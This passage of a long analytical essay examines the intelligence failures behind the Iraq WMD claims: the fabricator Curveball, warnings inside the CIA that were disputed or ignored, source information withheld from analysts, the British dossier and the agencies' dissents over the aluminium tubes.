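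WINPAC's analysts disregarded the wall because they could not reconcile it with the rest of Curveball's account, which they found plausible. They also suggested that it might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool American satellites. Iraq had deceived people before. It denied having had any biological weapons programme until 1995, and then admitted to making some 30,000 litres of agent. But the analysts had no separate evidence that the wall was a fake. They could have tested the idea by checking earlier and later images, since a temporary wall should be missing from some of them.

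Analysts reasoned the same way when satellite images did not show mobile equipment at a site that another informant had described. They assumed that Iraq was hiding it. The CIA wrote in a memorandum for a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile plants were well hidden. The commission remarked that the analysts never seemed to have considered that the searches had failed because the plants were not there.

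In April 2002 a second foreign service that received Curveball's reports, which the newspaper identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. But it also said that it was not convinced he was wholly reliable, had found inconsistencies in his reporting, and thought some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. It still officially supported his reporting.

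CIA analysts working on biological weapons saw these warnings. WINPAC's lead analyst on the subject had close relations with the division of the operations directorate that handled most of the messages about Curveball. Analysts outside the CIA did not see the agency's operational messages about him. An INR biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee's staff that he had not known of the suspected drinking problem.

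Readers of the October 2002 estimate learned even less. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant that his account was technically plausible. A reader who did not know that convention would have thought the agencies had found him trustworthy. The estimate did not mention that American intelligence had never had direct access to him or that his handlers found him difficult. It also attributed its information on the mobile plants to multiple sources, although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject and each of the others only one.

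### The lunch and the December meeting

The CIA began to press harder for access only around the time the estimate came out. James Pavitt, who ran the operations directorate, wanted more confidence in Curveball, and his office asked Tyler Drumheller, the chief of its European division, to approach the Germans. In late September or early October 2002, Drumheller took the BND's Washington representative to lunch. According to Drumheller, the representative told him not to bother because Curveball was "crazy". The representative also told him that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment.

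According to Prados, George Tenet wrote in his memoir that the German, when asked about the lunch several years later, denied calling Curveball a fabricator. He said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even this milder warning would have been important to anyone who knew how much of the estimate depended on Curveball, but Drumheller did not know. He passed the warning to Pavitt's office, his own staff and WINPAC, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other evidence. Pavitt later said that he, too, had been unaware in December 2002 of how central Curveball was. The BND agreed that autumn to accept written questions from CIA analysts but still refused an interview.

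In December an executive assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, looked into the matter because the President or another senior official was likely to speak publicly about Iraq's weapons. On the 18th he met Margaret Henoch, who led the group in Drumheller's division that covered Germany. That afternoon the division again asked the BND for access to Curveball. The assistant then called a second meeting for the 19th to settle the CIA's view of Curveball's reporting.

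Before the meeting, Henoch e-mailed several operations officers, beginning "Although no one asked". She wrote that Curveball had probably had some access to some of the information, and that he had been more helpful when he needed to resettle, possibly because he was "embellishing, a bit". She recalled telling the others at the meeting about the lunch, and arguing that Curveball's reporting had improved suspiciously over time and fallen away once he had his residence papers. In her view, the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described, and he could have taken some of the rest from public sources.

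WINPAC's analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. She also questioned whether Henoch knew the reporting well enough to judge it. Both women described the exchange as fairly heated. The executive assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers. He also understood the stakes, telling the commission that without Curveball the judgment on biological weapons had one other human source behind it, "but not much more".

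The next day he wrote a memorandum on the meeting. He began by stating that the US agencies and several foreign services had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review", and gave five reasons:

- His reporting was detailed and technical.
- Technical intelligence confirmed that buildings he had described existed.
- UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation.
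- American contractors had shown that the design worked.
- A second émigré had reported that Iraqis loaded munitions with agent from a mobile facility.

None of these established that Curveball had seen what he described. The assistant did mention that "legitimate questions" about Curveball remained because the BND would not grant access to him. In a later section, he noted that the BND might now be lowering its opinion of Curveball. But the commission concluded that the assistant had played down the division's doubts. The assistant told the commission's staff that he would have used the memorandum to brief McLaughlin at their daily meeting.

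Also on 20 December, the BND again refused access but agreed to let the Americans use the information publicly if they protected the source. Prados reports that a letter to Tenet from the head of the BND arrived with the cable from Berlin. Tenet wrote that he never received the letter, which went to Drumheller, and heard only that the Germans had cleared the material. If he is right, the division trying to warn the CIA's leaders also failed to give them a useful document.

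### January 2003

On 24 January the CIA asked its station in Germany to obtain transcripts of Curveball's interviews by the 27th. The station replied on the 27th that it was still trying, that the BND had not been able to verify his information, and that "the source himself is problematical". It left the decision to headquarters, but advised that using unverifiable information on so important a subject "should take the most serious consideration".

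Drumheller's division then sent McLaughlin's assistant an e-mail that Henoch had drafted. She wrote that the BND could not vouch for the information, and feared that Curveball had not had direct access and that much of what he reported was not secret. She also offered some reassurance to anyone who wanted to use his claims, writing that neither the BND nor, in its opinion, Curveball would contradict the Americans in public if they did not name their source.

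McLaughlin took the question to WINPAC's analyst, who strongly assured him that the reporting was credible. Asking her was natural because she knew the material best, but her judgment was the one in dispute. On 3 February his assistant asked the division to check again on Curveball's whereabouts and on the likely reaction in Germany after Powell's speech. By then the assistant's stated worry was that Curveball might talk to the press or that the press might report doubts about him.

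Three conversations about Curveball are in dispute. The commission set out both sides in *Case Study*, without giving the names of Drumheller and Henoch.

| Conversation | What the doubters recalled | What the senior official recalled | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Pavitt, about 20 December 2002 | Henoch repeated her concerns. Pavitt told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it | Pavitt did not recall the meeting, but would have agreed that it was the analysts' decision | Pavitt's deputy did not specifically recall it either, but said that people at the CIA generally knew of the concerns |
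| With McLaughlin, late January 2003 | Drumheller said that Curveball could be a fabricator. McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin remembered no such meeting or warning, and said he would never have let the material into the speech after one | Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about it. McLaughlin's official calendar had no entry for it |
| With Tenet, by telephone, 4 February 2003 | Drumheller said around midnight that the German reporting had problems. Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted | Tenet rang earlier in the evening for a telephone number, and they did not discuss Curveball | Both men agree that Tenet called |

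Drumheller also said that he had struck Curveball's material out of a draft of the speech and telephoned McLaughlin's assistant about it. The assistant remembered neither the deletions nor the call. Another operations officer remembered Drumheller saying that the Germans themselves thought Curveball was a "flake". That officer said he had sent a summary of Drumheller's concerns to another of McLaughlin's aides, but he did not recall any specific deletions.

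When the commission published these accounts, Tenet issued a seven-page denial. The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence* quotes him as calling it "stunning and deeply disturbing" that the information, if true, had never been brought to him. McLaughlin said he could not understand why officers had passed up so many chances to warn him. Drumheller answered in his memoir that a pile of documents two feet high supported him. Prados finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

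The commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but less sure that he had heard the detailed reasons Henoch gave to more junior officials. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders told Powell about the doubts, and noted that the criticism became less pointed in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. Neither of the Henoch e-mails it quotes, for example, calls Curveball a fabricator, the word Drumheller remembers using to McLaughlin. Once the weapons had failed to appear, the officers who had doubted Curveball had reason to remember being blunt, and their superiors had reason to remember hearing little. The messages written at the time are better evidence than either side's memory, and they show real doubts in fairly mild language.

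None of this was in the Senate committee's report of July 2004. Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, acknowledged that the commission had found details that his year-long inquiry had not. The CIA also cut 16% of the words from the public version of the committee's report, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004). Large parts of the committee's discussion of its conclusions were still awaiting review when the report came out.

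### The e-mails before Powell's speech

The committee did find another attempt to stop the use of Curveball. In early February the CIA gave the biological section of Powell's draft to the doctor who had met Curveball in 2000. The doctor had already argued many times with WINPAC's lead analyst over such sources. On 4 February, the day before the speech, he wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons because he felt he had to put his concerns on record. He described the hangover and asked how thoroughly the Germans had vetted Curveball. He added that they had been trying to establish whether Curveball was who he said he was. He thought these questions needed answers before the government made Curveball "the backbone" of a major finding.

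The deputy chief wrote back that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that the "Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. But he also invited the doctor to talk it over, and wrote that if the doctor honestly had reservations, they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning in the interest of truth. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* interpreted the reply as a sign that the agency did not welcome such doubts.

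The deputy chief gave the committee's staff a different explanation. He said he had concluded from reading the *Washington Post* that war was inevitable. Nobody had pressed him or his fellow collectors, he said, and he had been trying to calm a friend. He and the doctor met that evening. The doctor remembered hearing that the speech was too far along to change. The deputy chief was not sure he had said so, but thought that if he had, it was to avoid telling the doctor that his concerns were nothing new. He did nothing more because he assumed WINPAC would have resolved those concerns before letting the material go forward. He also said his superiors had heard the doctor's concerns repeatedly and did not want to hear them again.

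The e-mail supports the view that politics discouraged doubt, since its author plainly thought the truth about Curveball would not affect the decision to go to war. The deputy chief's explanation is also believable, and in some ways more troubling. The doctor had raised his objection so often that his colleagues treated it as settled, although nobody had shown he was wrong. Tenet told the committee's staff that the concerns should have been "up on the table" and could have been given a healthy debate, but that they never reached him.

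On 5 February Powell described Curveball's evidence to the Security Council, with Tenet sitting behind him. Powell had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove weak material from the speech. A State Department official who worked on the speech told the committee's staff that everything in it was supposed to be corroborated. BND officials said they were shocked as they watched.

### Travel records and an interview

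Curveball's story did not hold up once Americans could check it in Iraq. In the summer of 2003 a team of analysts went there to investigate the two captured trailers and his other claims. The people he had named as project members all denied knowing anything about it, and the supposed designers had never heard of him. In September, WINPAC analysts interviewed his former supervisors, who said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun at his office. His family said he had spent long periods abroad between then and 1999 and was out of Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. Friends called him a "congenital liar", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

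By the end of October the analysts in Iraq had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Managers at headquarters and some WINPAC colleagues still defended it. Cirincione emphasised the removal of one of the doubters from WINPAC. Most analysts changed their minds in January 2004, when the CIA obtained travel records that confirmed the family's account.

In March 2004 the BND finally let the CIA question Curveball. The interviewers showed him satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf and asked how trailers could have got past a six-foot wall. He could not or would not explain. The interviewers concluded that he had invented his reporting, probably to win permanent asylum, and found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had coached him. CIA officials later said that he had combined real facts, internet research and gossip from former colleagues.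 In May the CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service recalled all his reports. In 2005 Curveball still insisted that his story was true.

The CIA's Inspector General gave three reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work first, the CIA was still trying to reach Curveball in person, and WINPAC's managers were struggling to resolve disagreements among their analysts. Managers feared that they would disown him and then find that his story held up under direct questioning. The agency had relied on Curveball before the war without being able to question him, but afterwards it treated that lack of access as a reason to wait before admitting that he had lied.

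### How much access would have changed

The March 2004 interview suggests that direct questioning would have exposed Curveball quickly. The question he could not answer depended on images that two foreign services had pointed out in 2001, so a competent interviewer could have asked it before the estimate. The doctor's visit supports the same view, because in one morning, without asking Curveball anything, the doctor learned that one of the BND's reasons for keeping Americans away was false.

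But the CIA's interviewers had advantages in 2004 that nobody had in 2002. They had the travel records and the statements of his family and supervisors, and most analysts had already decided that he was lying. The BND's officers, by contrast, had no independent facts about his life in Iraq. They saw him regularly, with specialists to help them, and privately came to doubt him, but the service still officially stood by him. Apart from the wall, an American interviewer in 2001 would have had little more to go on than they did.

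The evidence from WINPAC counts more strongly against the idea that secrecy caused the error. Its analysts knew about the hangover, the disappearances, MI6's reservations and the wall, and still believed Curveball. INR's analyst, who had not heard about the suspected drinking, did not dissent from the biological judgment, and the Senate committee found that the agencies' views on this were broadly consistent. Knowing more seems to have made little difference to weapons analysts. But the comparison is imperfect because the other agencies relied partly on the CIA's word that Curveball was credible. If they had seen the warnings, some might have objected. In the summer of 2003, when DIA and INR analysts could examine the trailers, several grew doubtful.

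Most of those who doubted Curveball before the war were people whose work involved assessing human sources, such as Henoch and Drumheller, or the one man who had met him. They did not need his reports to complete a picture of Iraq's programme. The WINPAC analysts started from the technical content of the reports, which fitted what they expected, and treated his behaviour as a nuisance. Pavitt and the Defense HUMINT Service both held that analysts should decide whether to believe a source, so the CIA left that decision to the people most invested in him.

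The commission thought the CIA's leaders should have pushed harder for access, even if that considerably damaged their relations with the Germans. But it blamed the error "first and foremost" on strong assumptions about Iraq, which led the agencies to accept one unvetted man's word as enough for high confidence. That seems right about the underlying belief, which predated Curveball and would have survived his exposure. But it may understate how much access could have improved the estimate itself. In 1999, before he began to talk, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "probably" continuing work to develop and produce biological agents. Without him, they would have had little basis for going beyond that, and none for describing a fleet of mobile factories in detail.

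## Source information withheld from analysts and collectors

WINPAC's analysts believed Curveball despite knowing a good deal about him, but most people who worked on Iraq's weapons knew much less about the sources behind their reports. Analysts often did not know who had supplied a report, or whether two reports came from the same person. Conclusions 19 to 21 of the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* cover information that did not pass from collectors to analysts, from analysts to collectors, and from liaison services to the American agencies.

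### What analysts knew about a source

A report from a human source normally includes a line or two about him, meant to help analysts decide how far to trust him without revealing who he is. The commission found that these descriptions were often too vague to help. Its example is the CIA's report on a trip to Niger by Joseph Wilson, a former American ambassador, to look into an alleged sale of uranium to Iraq. The CIA described Wilson as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". Wilson was an American visitor who could pass on only what people in Niger chose to tell him, but an analyst who read that description might have pictured a Nigerien official who had seen the contracts.

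Analysts also couldn't tell from most CIA reports whether the same informant had supplied earlier ones, so five reports might have come from one source or from five independent ones. Collectors usually withheld operational details too, such as how a source behaved or what his handlers thought of him. The commission described a strong institutional bias against sharing these details. The CIA's operations directorate was often reluctant to give them to the CIA's own analysts, let alone to other agencies, and the NSA was reluctant to share raw data with anyone outside the NSA.

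Collectors often did not know which reports analysts relied on. An officer who knows that a source is weak has little reason to protest if he thinks nobody is relying on that source, and several CIA officers reasoned this way about Curveball. According to the commission, the people who coordinated the estimate did not know how much the judgment on biological weapons depended on a single source, Curveball, or that the Defense HUMINT Service had already declared another source a fabricator.

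Liaison services, fearing leaks, withheld details from the Americans, including the identities of two people. One was the real source of an informant's account of mobile biological weapons plants, and the other was behind a foreign service's claim to have confirmed the Niger deal.

### Repetition mistaken for corroboration

Several reports justify more confidence when their sources are independent than when they all repeat one source. Suppose a reader thinks Iraq is equally likely to have a certain weapon or not, which means odds of 1 to 1. He then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the weapon exists as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the report triples the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If four sources who know nothing of each other supply such reports, each report triples the odds, and they reach 81 to 1, or almost 99%. But if one source told his story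 once and it circulated in four reports, the last three add nothing and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Often the reader cannot tell which of these has happened. Suppose that a source would report the weapon 60% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it did not, which keeps the ratio at three. If the weapon existed, four separate sources would all report it only about 13% of the time, but one source whose story circulated four times would produce four matching reports 60% of the time. Agreement is therefore some evidence of a common source. Suppose the reader starts out 90% sure that the four reports come from separate sources, and still gives even odds that the weapon exists. Averaged over both possibilities about the sources, the reader would see four matching reports 17.7% of the time if the weapon exists and 2.1% of the time if it does not. Four matching reports should therefore raise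 the odds that it exists to only about 8 to 1, rather than the 81 to 1 that would follow if the sources were certainly separate.

Miscounting sources matters less to someone who has nearly made up his mind. Suppose an analyst starts 90% sure that the weapon exists, which is odds of 9 to 1, and each independent source triples those odds. One source takes him to 27 to 1 (96%) and four take him to 729 to 1 (99.9%), but he would probably write much the same paper either way. The error does more harm to a reader with no firm view, such as a senator deciding how to vote. Hidden sourcing may therefore better explain why the estimate persuaded people than why analysts believed it.

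Counting sources correctly does not protect analysts from a fabricator. A man who wants asylum may tell the same story whether or not the weapon exists, and in that case his report should not change their estimate of how likely it is to exist.

In his speech to the UN, Colin Powell cited four human sources on the mobile plants. Notes in *Case Study* and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's account show what became of those sources.

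| Source | Powell's description | Reports on mobile facilities | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | A chemical engineer who was present at production runs | About 100 | He invented his account. The CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service recalled it in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | A civil engineer "in a position to know the details" | One, in June 2001 | In October 2003 he was reported as saying that the site had no equipment for making biological weapons |
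| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress | An Iraqi major | One, in March 2002 | The Defense HUMINT Service had issued a fabrication notice in May 2002 |
| A fourth informant | A source "in a position to know" | One | The CIA found that the information had come to him from someone else |

Even before these problems came to light, the reports corroborated each other less than their number suggested. The defector had described mobile research laboratories, not production plants, and said he did not know exactly what research went on in them. The doctor who had met Curveball in 2000 also questioned the second asylum seeker's report in his e-mail on the day before Powell's speech. He wrote that nobody had evaluated the man's reliability and that the CIA had not given the report much credence when it came out, and he asked, "Why now?"

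The President's Daily Brief had the same fault. The commission found that articles in the Brief attributed information to multiple sources without making clear that most of it came from one of them. Some articles also used information from a source months after the notice identifying him as a fabricator.

### The Senate committee's findings on the CIA

The Senate committee put more of the blame on a single agency. It found that the CIA had abused its position, "particularly in terms of information sharing" (Conclusion 7). It also found that the CIA "withheld important information" about Curveball's reliability, and about other reporting redacted in the committee's report, from many analysts with a need to know it (Conclusion 51). More than a year after the invasion, the committee wrote that the CIA was still restricting sensitive reports from human sources too tightly and keeping important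 facts about those sources from analysts who needed them (Conclusion 81).

These conclusions are compatible with the need-to-know rule. The analysts had clearances and worked on the subject, so they should have had access under the rule. The committee found that significant intelligence never left the operations directorate's internal cables, and that CIA analysts often received sensitive material that their counterparts in other agencies did not.

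Giving analysts only part of the intelligence could be worse than giving them none. The CIA told other agencies that Iraq was trying to obtain mapping software that was useful only for maps of the United States. Many analysts inferred that Iraq might be planning to use its drones against American targets. The CIA had more information about the purchase, which the committee called essential to a fully informed judgment, but did not share it until well after the estimate came out. The public version of the committee's report does not include this information.

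Compartments also made it harder to find out afterwards what the agencies had known. Some of the CIA's human-source reports were in special access programmes, so only a small group with formal permission could read them. When officials gave such reports to the committee, they warned that they could not be sure they had found them all, because searching across compartments was difficult. If the agencies could not be sure of finding every report for a Senate inquiry, an analyst on a deadline had little chance of finding them all.

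The committee's findings on terrorism make it harder to blame the weapons error on restriction alone. Conclusion 9 describes the same practices in reporting on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Source-protection policies "direct or encourage reports officers to exclude relevant detail", and only CIA analysts received the operational background to the reports. Yet the committee judged that the agencies' analysis of the relationship had so far proved accurate and that the missing detail had not affected it. The analysts told readers when a claim rested on a single source, an untested one or a foreign service, and in one paper they explained that they had deliberately interpreted the evidence aggressively. They worked under much the same restrictions as the weapons analysts and did much better, though their candour may not be the only reason, since they seem to have had no firm belief in an alliance to begin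 with.

### A fabricator whose report stayed in use

The Iraqi National Congress was an exile group that wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein. In February 2002 its representatives in Washington brought the DIA a man who had defected from Iraq a few months earlier. The Senate committee reports that the DIA officer who debriefed him thought that some of his information seemed accurate, that much of it "appeared embellished", and that someone had coached him. In March the DIA circulated his account of mobile laboratories without these doubts. It described him as a first-time source "who is considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph test.

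By April, according to a CIA assessment, the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service had dropped him after four meetings because it suspected he was a fabricator. The fabrication notice, issued in May, called some of his information "pure fabrication". The DIA also went back to the polygraph examiner and learned that the test had not fully explored some areas.

But the service did not recall the March report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who found the report in a database still saw a source described as reliable. To avoid relying on it, he had to remember the notice and realise that it applied to this report. The commission observed that this link was not always obvious from the text. In July 2002 the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia sent the State Department an assessment of the group's defectors that mentioned the concerns about this one. That month, analysts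 used this defector's information again in a paper on Iraq's biological weapons. The information later appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech.

The estimate gave the man's name and his link to the exile group, so a reader with a good memory could have caught the mistake. But its drafters had not cited the DIA's report. Their source list instead gives a May 2002 *Vanity Fair* article in which the same man appears as an unnamed defector. Recalling the DIA's report would have marked it as false but left the article unchanged.

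The Defense HUMINT Service had one more chance to stop the claim when one of its division chiefs, who knew about the fabrication notice, attended the CIA meetings on 2 and 3 February 2003 at which officials went over Powell's draft. He did not object, and later said he had not realised that the information came from this source. The commission blamed the service for failing to check beforehand what Powell planned to use.

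Secrecy explains only part of this. The service had told other agencies that the man was a fabricator, and the report stayed in use mainly because of poor record-keeping. Still, if the draft had identified the source of each claim, the division chief would presumably have recognised this one. The CIA concluded after the war that this defector and another from the same group, who had described a possible new nuclear facility, had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. But the government kept using the report for nine months after officially declaring its source a fabricator.

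### The British report that the experts could not see

In Britain, compartmentation affected a published judgment more directly. In September 2002, Tony Blair's government was preparing its dossier on Iraq's weapons. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff thought the intelligence they had seen did not support the draft's claims about Iraq's current production of chemical and biological weapons. Their chief, Brian Jones, ran the branch for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

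On 11 September MI6 issued a report from a new source that appeared to confirm that production was under way. MI6 showed the report only to a very small circle of senior readers, which did not include Jones or his staff. Jones's superiors relied on it to justify the certainty of the dossier, which the government published on 24 September. Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, later explained to Robin Butler's review that the source was at a delicate early stage and MI6 wanted as few people as possible to know it existed. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, set out this explanation and Butler's response.

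Butler accepted that MI6 had reason to be careful but found no "insuperable obstacle" to showing the report to the experts. In passages quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, he thought that withholding it made the dossier more definite about chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified and deprived MI6 of advice that would have helped it judge its source. The Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that approves British assessments, had no reason to know that the experts had not examined the report.

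MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, together with another dated 23 September 2002, after which the supposed source denied having provided the information. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can see secret material, looked into the experts' complaint that year. It read the restricted intelligence and wrote that it understood why the intelligence chiefs had taken their view. The committee's report did not mention that MI6 had withdrawn the intelligence. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, Blair and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, learned of the withdrawal only through Butler's review, which reported a year later.

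Jones went public in February 2004. The Independent's *Intelligence chief's bombshell* reports his view that the dossier was "misleading" about Iraq's chemical and biological capability and that the experts had failed to get their opinions reflected in it.

This case supports the closed-channels explanation better than Curveball's does. The experts knew the subject and already doubted the claim, but their superiors overrode them with evidence that they could not examine and so could hardly dispute. The experts might still have missed the problem if they had seen the report, because it came from a new source with no record to check. They were also disputing how certain the government could be about current production, so winning the argument would probably have made the dossier more cautious without clearing Iraq.

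### Protecting sources

The best defence of these restrictions is that exposing a source can get people killed. In early February 2003 the CIA division that dealt with the Germans warned that if Curveball's identity came out, "the family he left in Iraq will be killed". Wider sharing could also have led foreign intelligence services to stop helping the Americans. When the head of the BND agreed in December 2003 to let the CIA question Curveball, several of his senior officers threatened to resign. The commission acknowledged the danger and asked for careful rules about who sees source information rather than unrestricted access.

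Much of the missing information could have been shared without identifying anyone. Analysts can tell that two reports came from the same informant if both carry the same code number. They can also be told that no American has met the informant, or that the informant's handlers have doubts. Code numbers carry some risk, because a traitor who collected everything one source had reported might work out who could have known all of it. Exposure could be fatal for a spy among Saddam's few confidants, but the risk is a much weaker reason to hide that a report came from a defector who had already talked to a magazine.

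The British source was a harder case, because MI6 believed it had a valuable new informant to protect. But showing the report to the people MI6 left out would have only slightly enlarged a very small circle of readers, and they were among the few in the government who could judge it properly.

### Repairs

The British and American governments both changed their procedures. The British measures appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the government's reply to Butler. The commission described the American measures in March 2005.

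| Problem | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Vague source descriptions | The CIA introduced fuller descriptions in September 2004 | The agencies agreed on standard terms |
| Analysts without access | The CIA ran a pilot programme for sharing between its operations officers and its analysts | MI6 and the Defence Intelligence Staff agreed on a way to widen the circulation of sensitive reports when necessary |
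| Unreliable reports in circulation | The Defense HUMINT Service began to reissue a fabricator's reports with the notice or recall attached. The CIA's director was working on a similar system for all agencies | MI6 appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the evaluation of sources and the quality of reports |
| Collectors unaware of how analysts use their reports | Collectors take part in an estimate from the start, and their agencies must check the reliability of the sources it uses | No specific measure |

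Britain also designated an officer to whom civilian staff in defence intelligence could take professional concerns, including dissent. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council created a national intelligence officer post to oversee its new checks on sources.

The commission thought it too early to tell whether the American measures would work. It doubted that the agencies' computer systems could link every report to later corrections, and it warned that pilot programmes were of little use unless the agencies adopted the results everywhere. It also found that, even after the repairs, no system recorded which sources each finished paper or briefing had drawn on. An agency could now mark a fabricated report as false but still had no reliable way to find every article in the President's Daily Brief that had relied on it.

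## The dissents in the estimate and why they changed little

Secrecy about sources explains little of the estimate's mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes. The agencies could measure the tubes, and by May 2001 the Department of Energy had worked out what they were for. The department, INR and the Air Force each recorded a dissent in the October 2002 estimate. All three were closer to the truth than the majority on the points they disputed, but the main conclusions stood.

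### How an agency records a dissent

An agency analyst, a member of the National Intelligence Council's staff or an outside expert may draft an estimate. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the meetings that follow are meant to produce a text that states the agencies' collective judgment without needless hedging. In 2002, the dissenting "footnotes" from INR and the Department of Energy were boxes of text. But the majority does not have to answer a dissent or change its own wording, so the agencies can publish both positions without settling the facts.

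The council's 1994 guidelines allow two to three weeks for an urgent estimate, and the one on Iraq took nineteen days. Agencies worked much faster during the Suez crisis of 1956, when they drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour and approved it within a few hours. In 2002, the origin of the text was probably a bigger problem than the speed. For the tubes, the drafters relied on a CIA paper from September, *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes*, and for most of the other nuclear material they used recent papers by the CIA and the DIA. The dissenters therefore had to argue against a case their opponents had already written, at a one-day meeting that also covered chemical and biological weapons, missiles and drones.

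INR's position was particularly weak because it had not yet published anything on the tubes or on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It gave the council a draft paper on the tubes beforehand, but did not publish the finished version until 9 October, eight days after the agency heads approved the estimate.

### What the dissenters disputed

| Agency | Majority judgment | Dissent | What the agency still accepted |
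|---|---|---|---|
| INR | Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the tubes are compelling evidence of this | The evidence is inadequate, and the tubes are probably for rockets | Saddam wants nuclear weapons and is making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire the means to build them |
| Department of Energy | The tubes are for centrifuges | The tubes are probably for rockets | Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme |
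| Air Force | Iraq is developing a drone that is probably intended to deliver biological agent | Other missions are more likely | The drones could deliver biological agent |

INR wrote that the activities the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, though it did not claim that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Because it did not see a comprehensive effort, it refused to guess when one had begun or when Iraq might produce a bomb. The Senate committee later agreed with INR that the evidence was not compelling. INR also called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

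The Department of Energy's position was harder to defend. It rejected the main piece of evidence for a revived nuclear programme but accepted the conclusion, because of several weaker pieces:

- Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which centrifuge plants need. But the reports on the magnets linked them to Iraq's missile programme. The estimate also claimed that many staff at a planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges before the Gulf War. They had in fact worked on a different enrichment method that uses large magnets.
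- The estimate stated that many nuclear scientists had recently moved back to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. When the Senate committee's staff asked for evidence of this, a CIA analyst could not find any.
- There was activity at sites that the agencies suspected of nuclear work. The same analyst told the staff that this was only the continuing work of people already there.
- Niger had supposedly agreed to sell Iraq uranium. No other agency gave this much weight, and the documents behind it were forgeries.

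In *Case Study*, the Robb-Silberman commission called the department's reasoning flawed. The national intelligence officer in charge of the estimate said he had questioned the department about it at the September meeting and still had not fully understood it. A former senior intelligence officer said that the position had "made sense politically but not substantively". Because the department did not follow its view of the tubes to the obvious conclusion, INR was alone in opposing the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, when it could have had the support of the government's main nuclear experts.

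In a simpler dissent, the Air Force wrote that delivering biological weapons was a possible mission for Iraq's small drones but not the most likely one. The head of a military service's intelligence arm can join the board that approves estimates when the subject falls within that service's field, as drones do for the Air Force. The Senate committee thought the Air Force's view fitted the reporting better than the majority's, since it received no reports that Iraq intended the small drones for chemical or biological weapons. Kerr notes that, according to the committee, most analysts also believed the drones were for conventional missions. If so, the dissenting footnote represented analysts' opinion better than the main text.

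No agency significantly dissented on biological weapons. The section on them drew on a draft that analysts from several agencies had revised in three rounds of e-mail. The DIA analyst who led that work told the committee's staff that his colleagues' comments added detail but did not significantly change any overall judgment.

### What the tubes were for

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a tube called a rotor. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle richer in the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them together. The rotors have to be light, strong and well balanced because they turn at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute for years.

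In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. The UN had banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose because they could have nuclear uses. Iraq therefore had reason to hide the purchase whether it was building centrifuges or rockets.

On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Department of Energy disagreed the next day. It pointed out that the tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraq was haggling over the price with several suppliers, which seemed more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. It had not yet found an Iraqi weapon that the tubes fitted, but on 9 May it reported that Iraq had used similar tubes to make an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81. Iraq had 160,000 such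 tubes in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996, when it declared them to UN inspectors.

Analysts had compared the newly ordered tubes with centrifuge rotors, and the Senate committee compared those same rotors with the rocket tubes. The measurements below are in millimetres.

| | Tubes Iraq wanted in 2001 | Rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Iraq's early oil centrifuge | Beams centrifuge | Closest Zippe centrifuge |
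|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 900 | 651 | About 900 | 332 |
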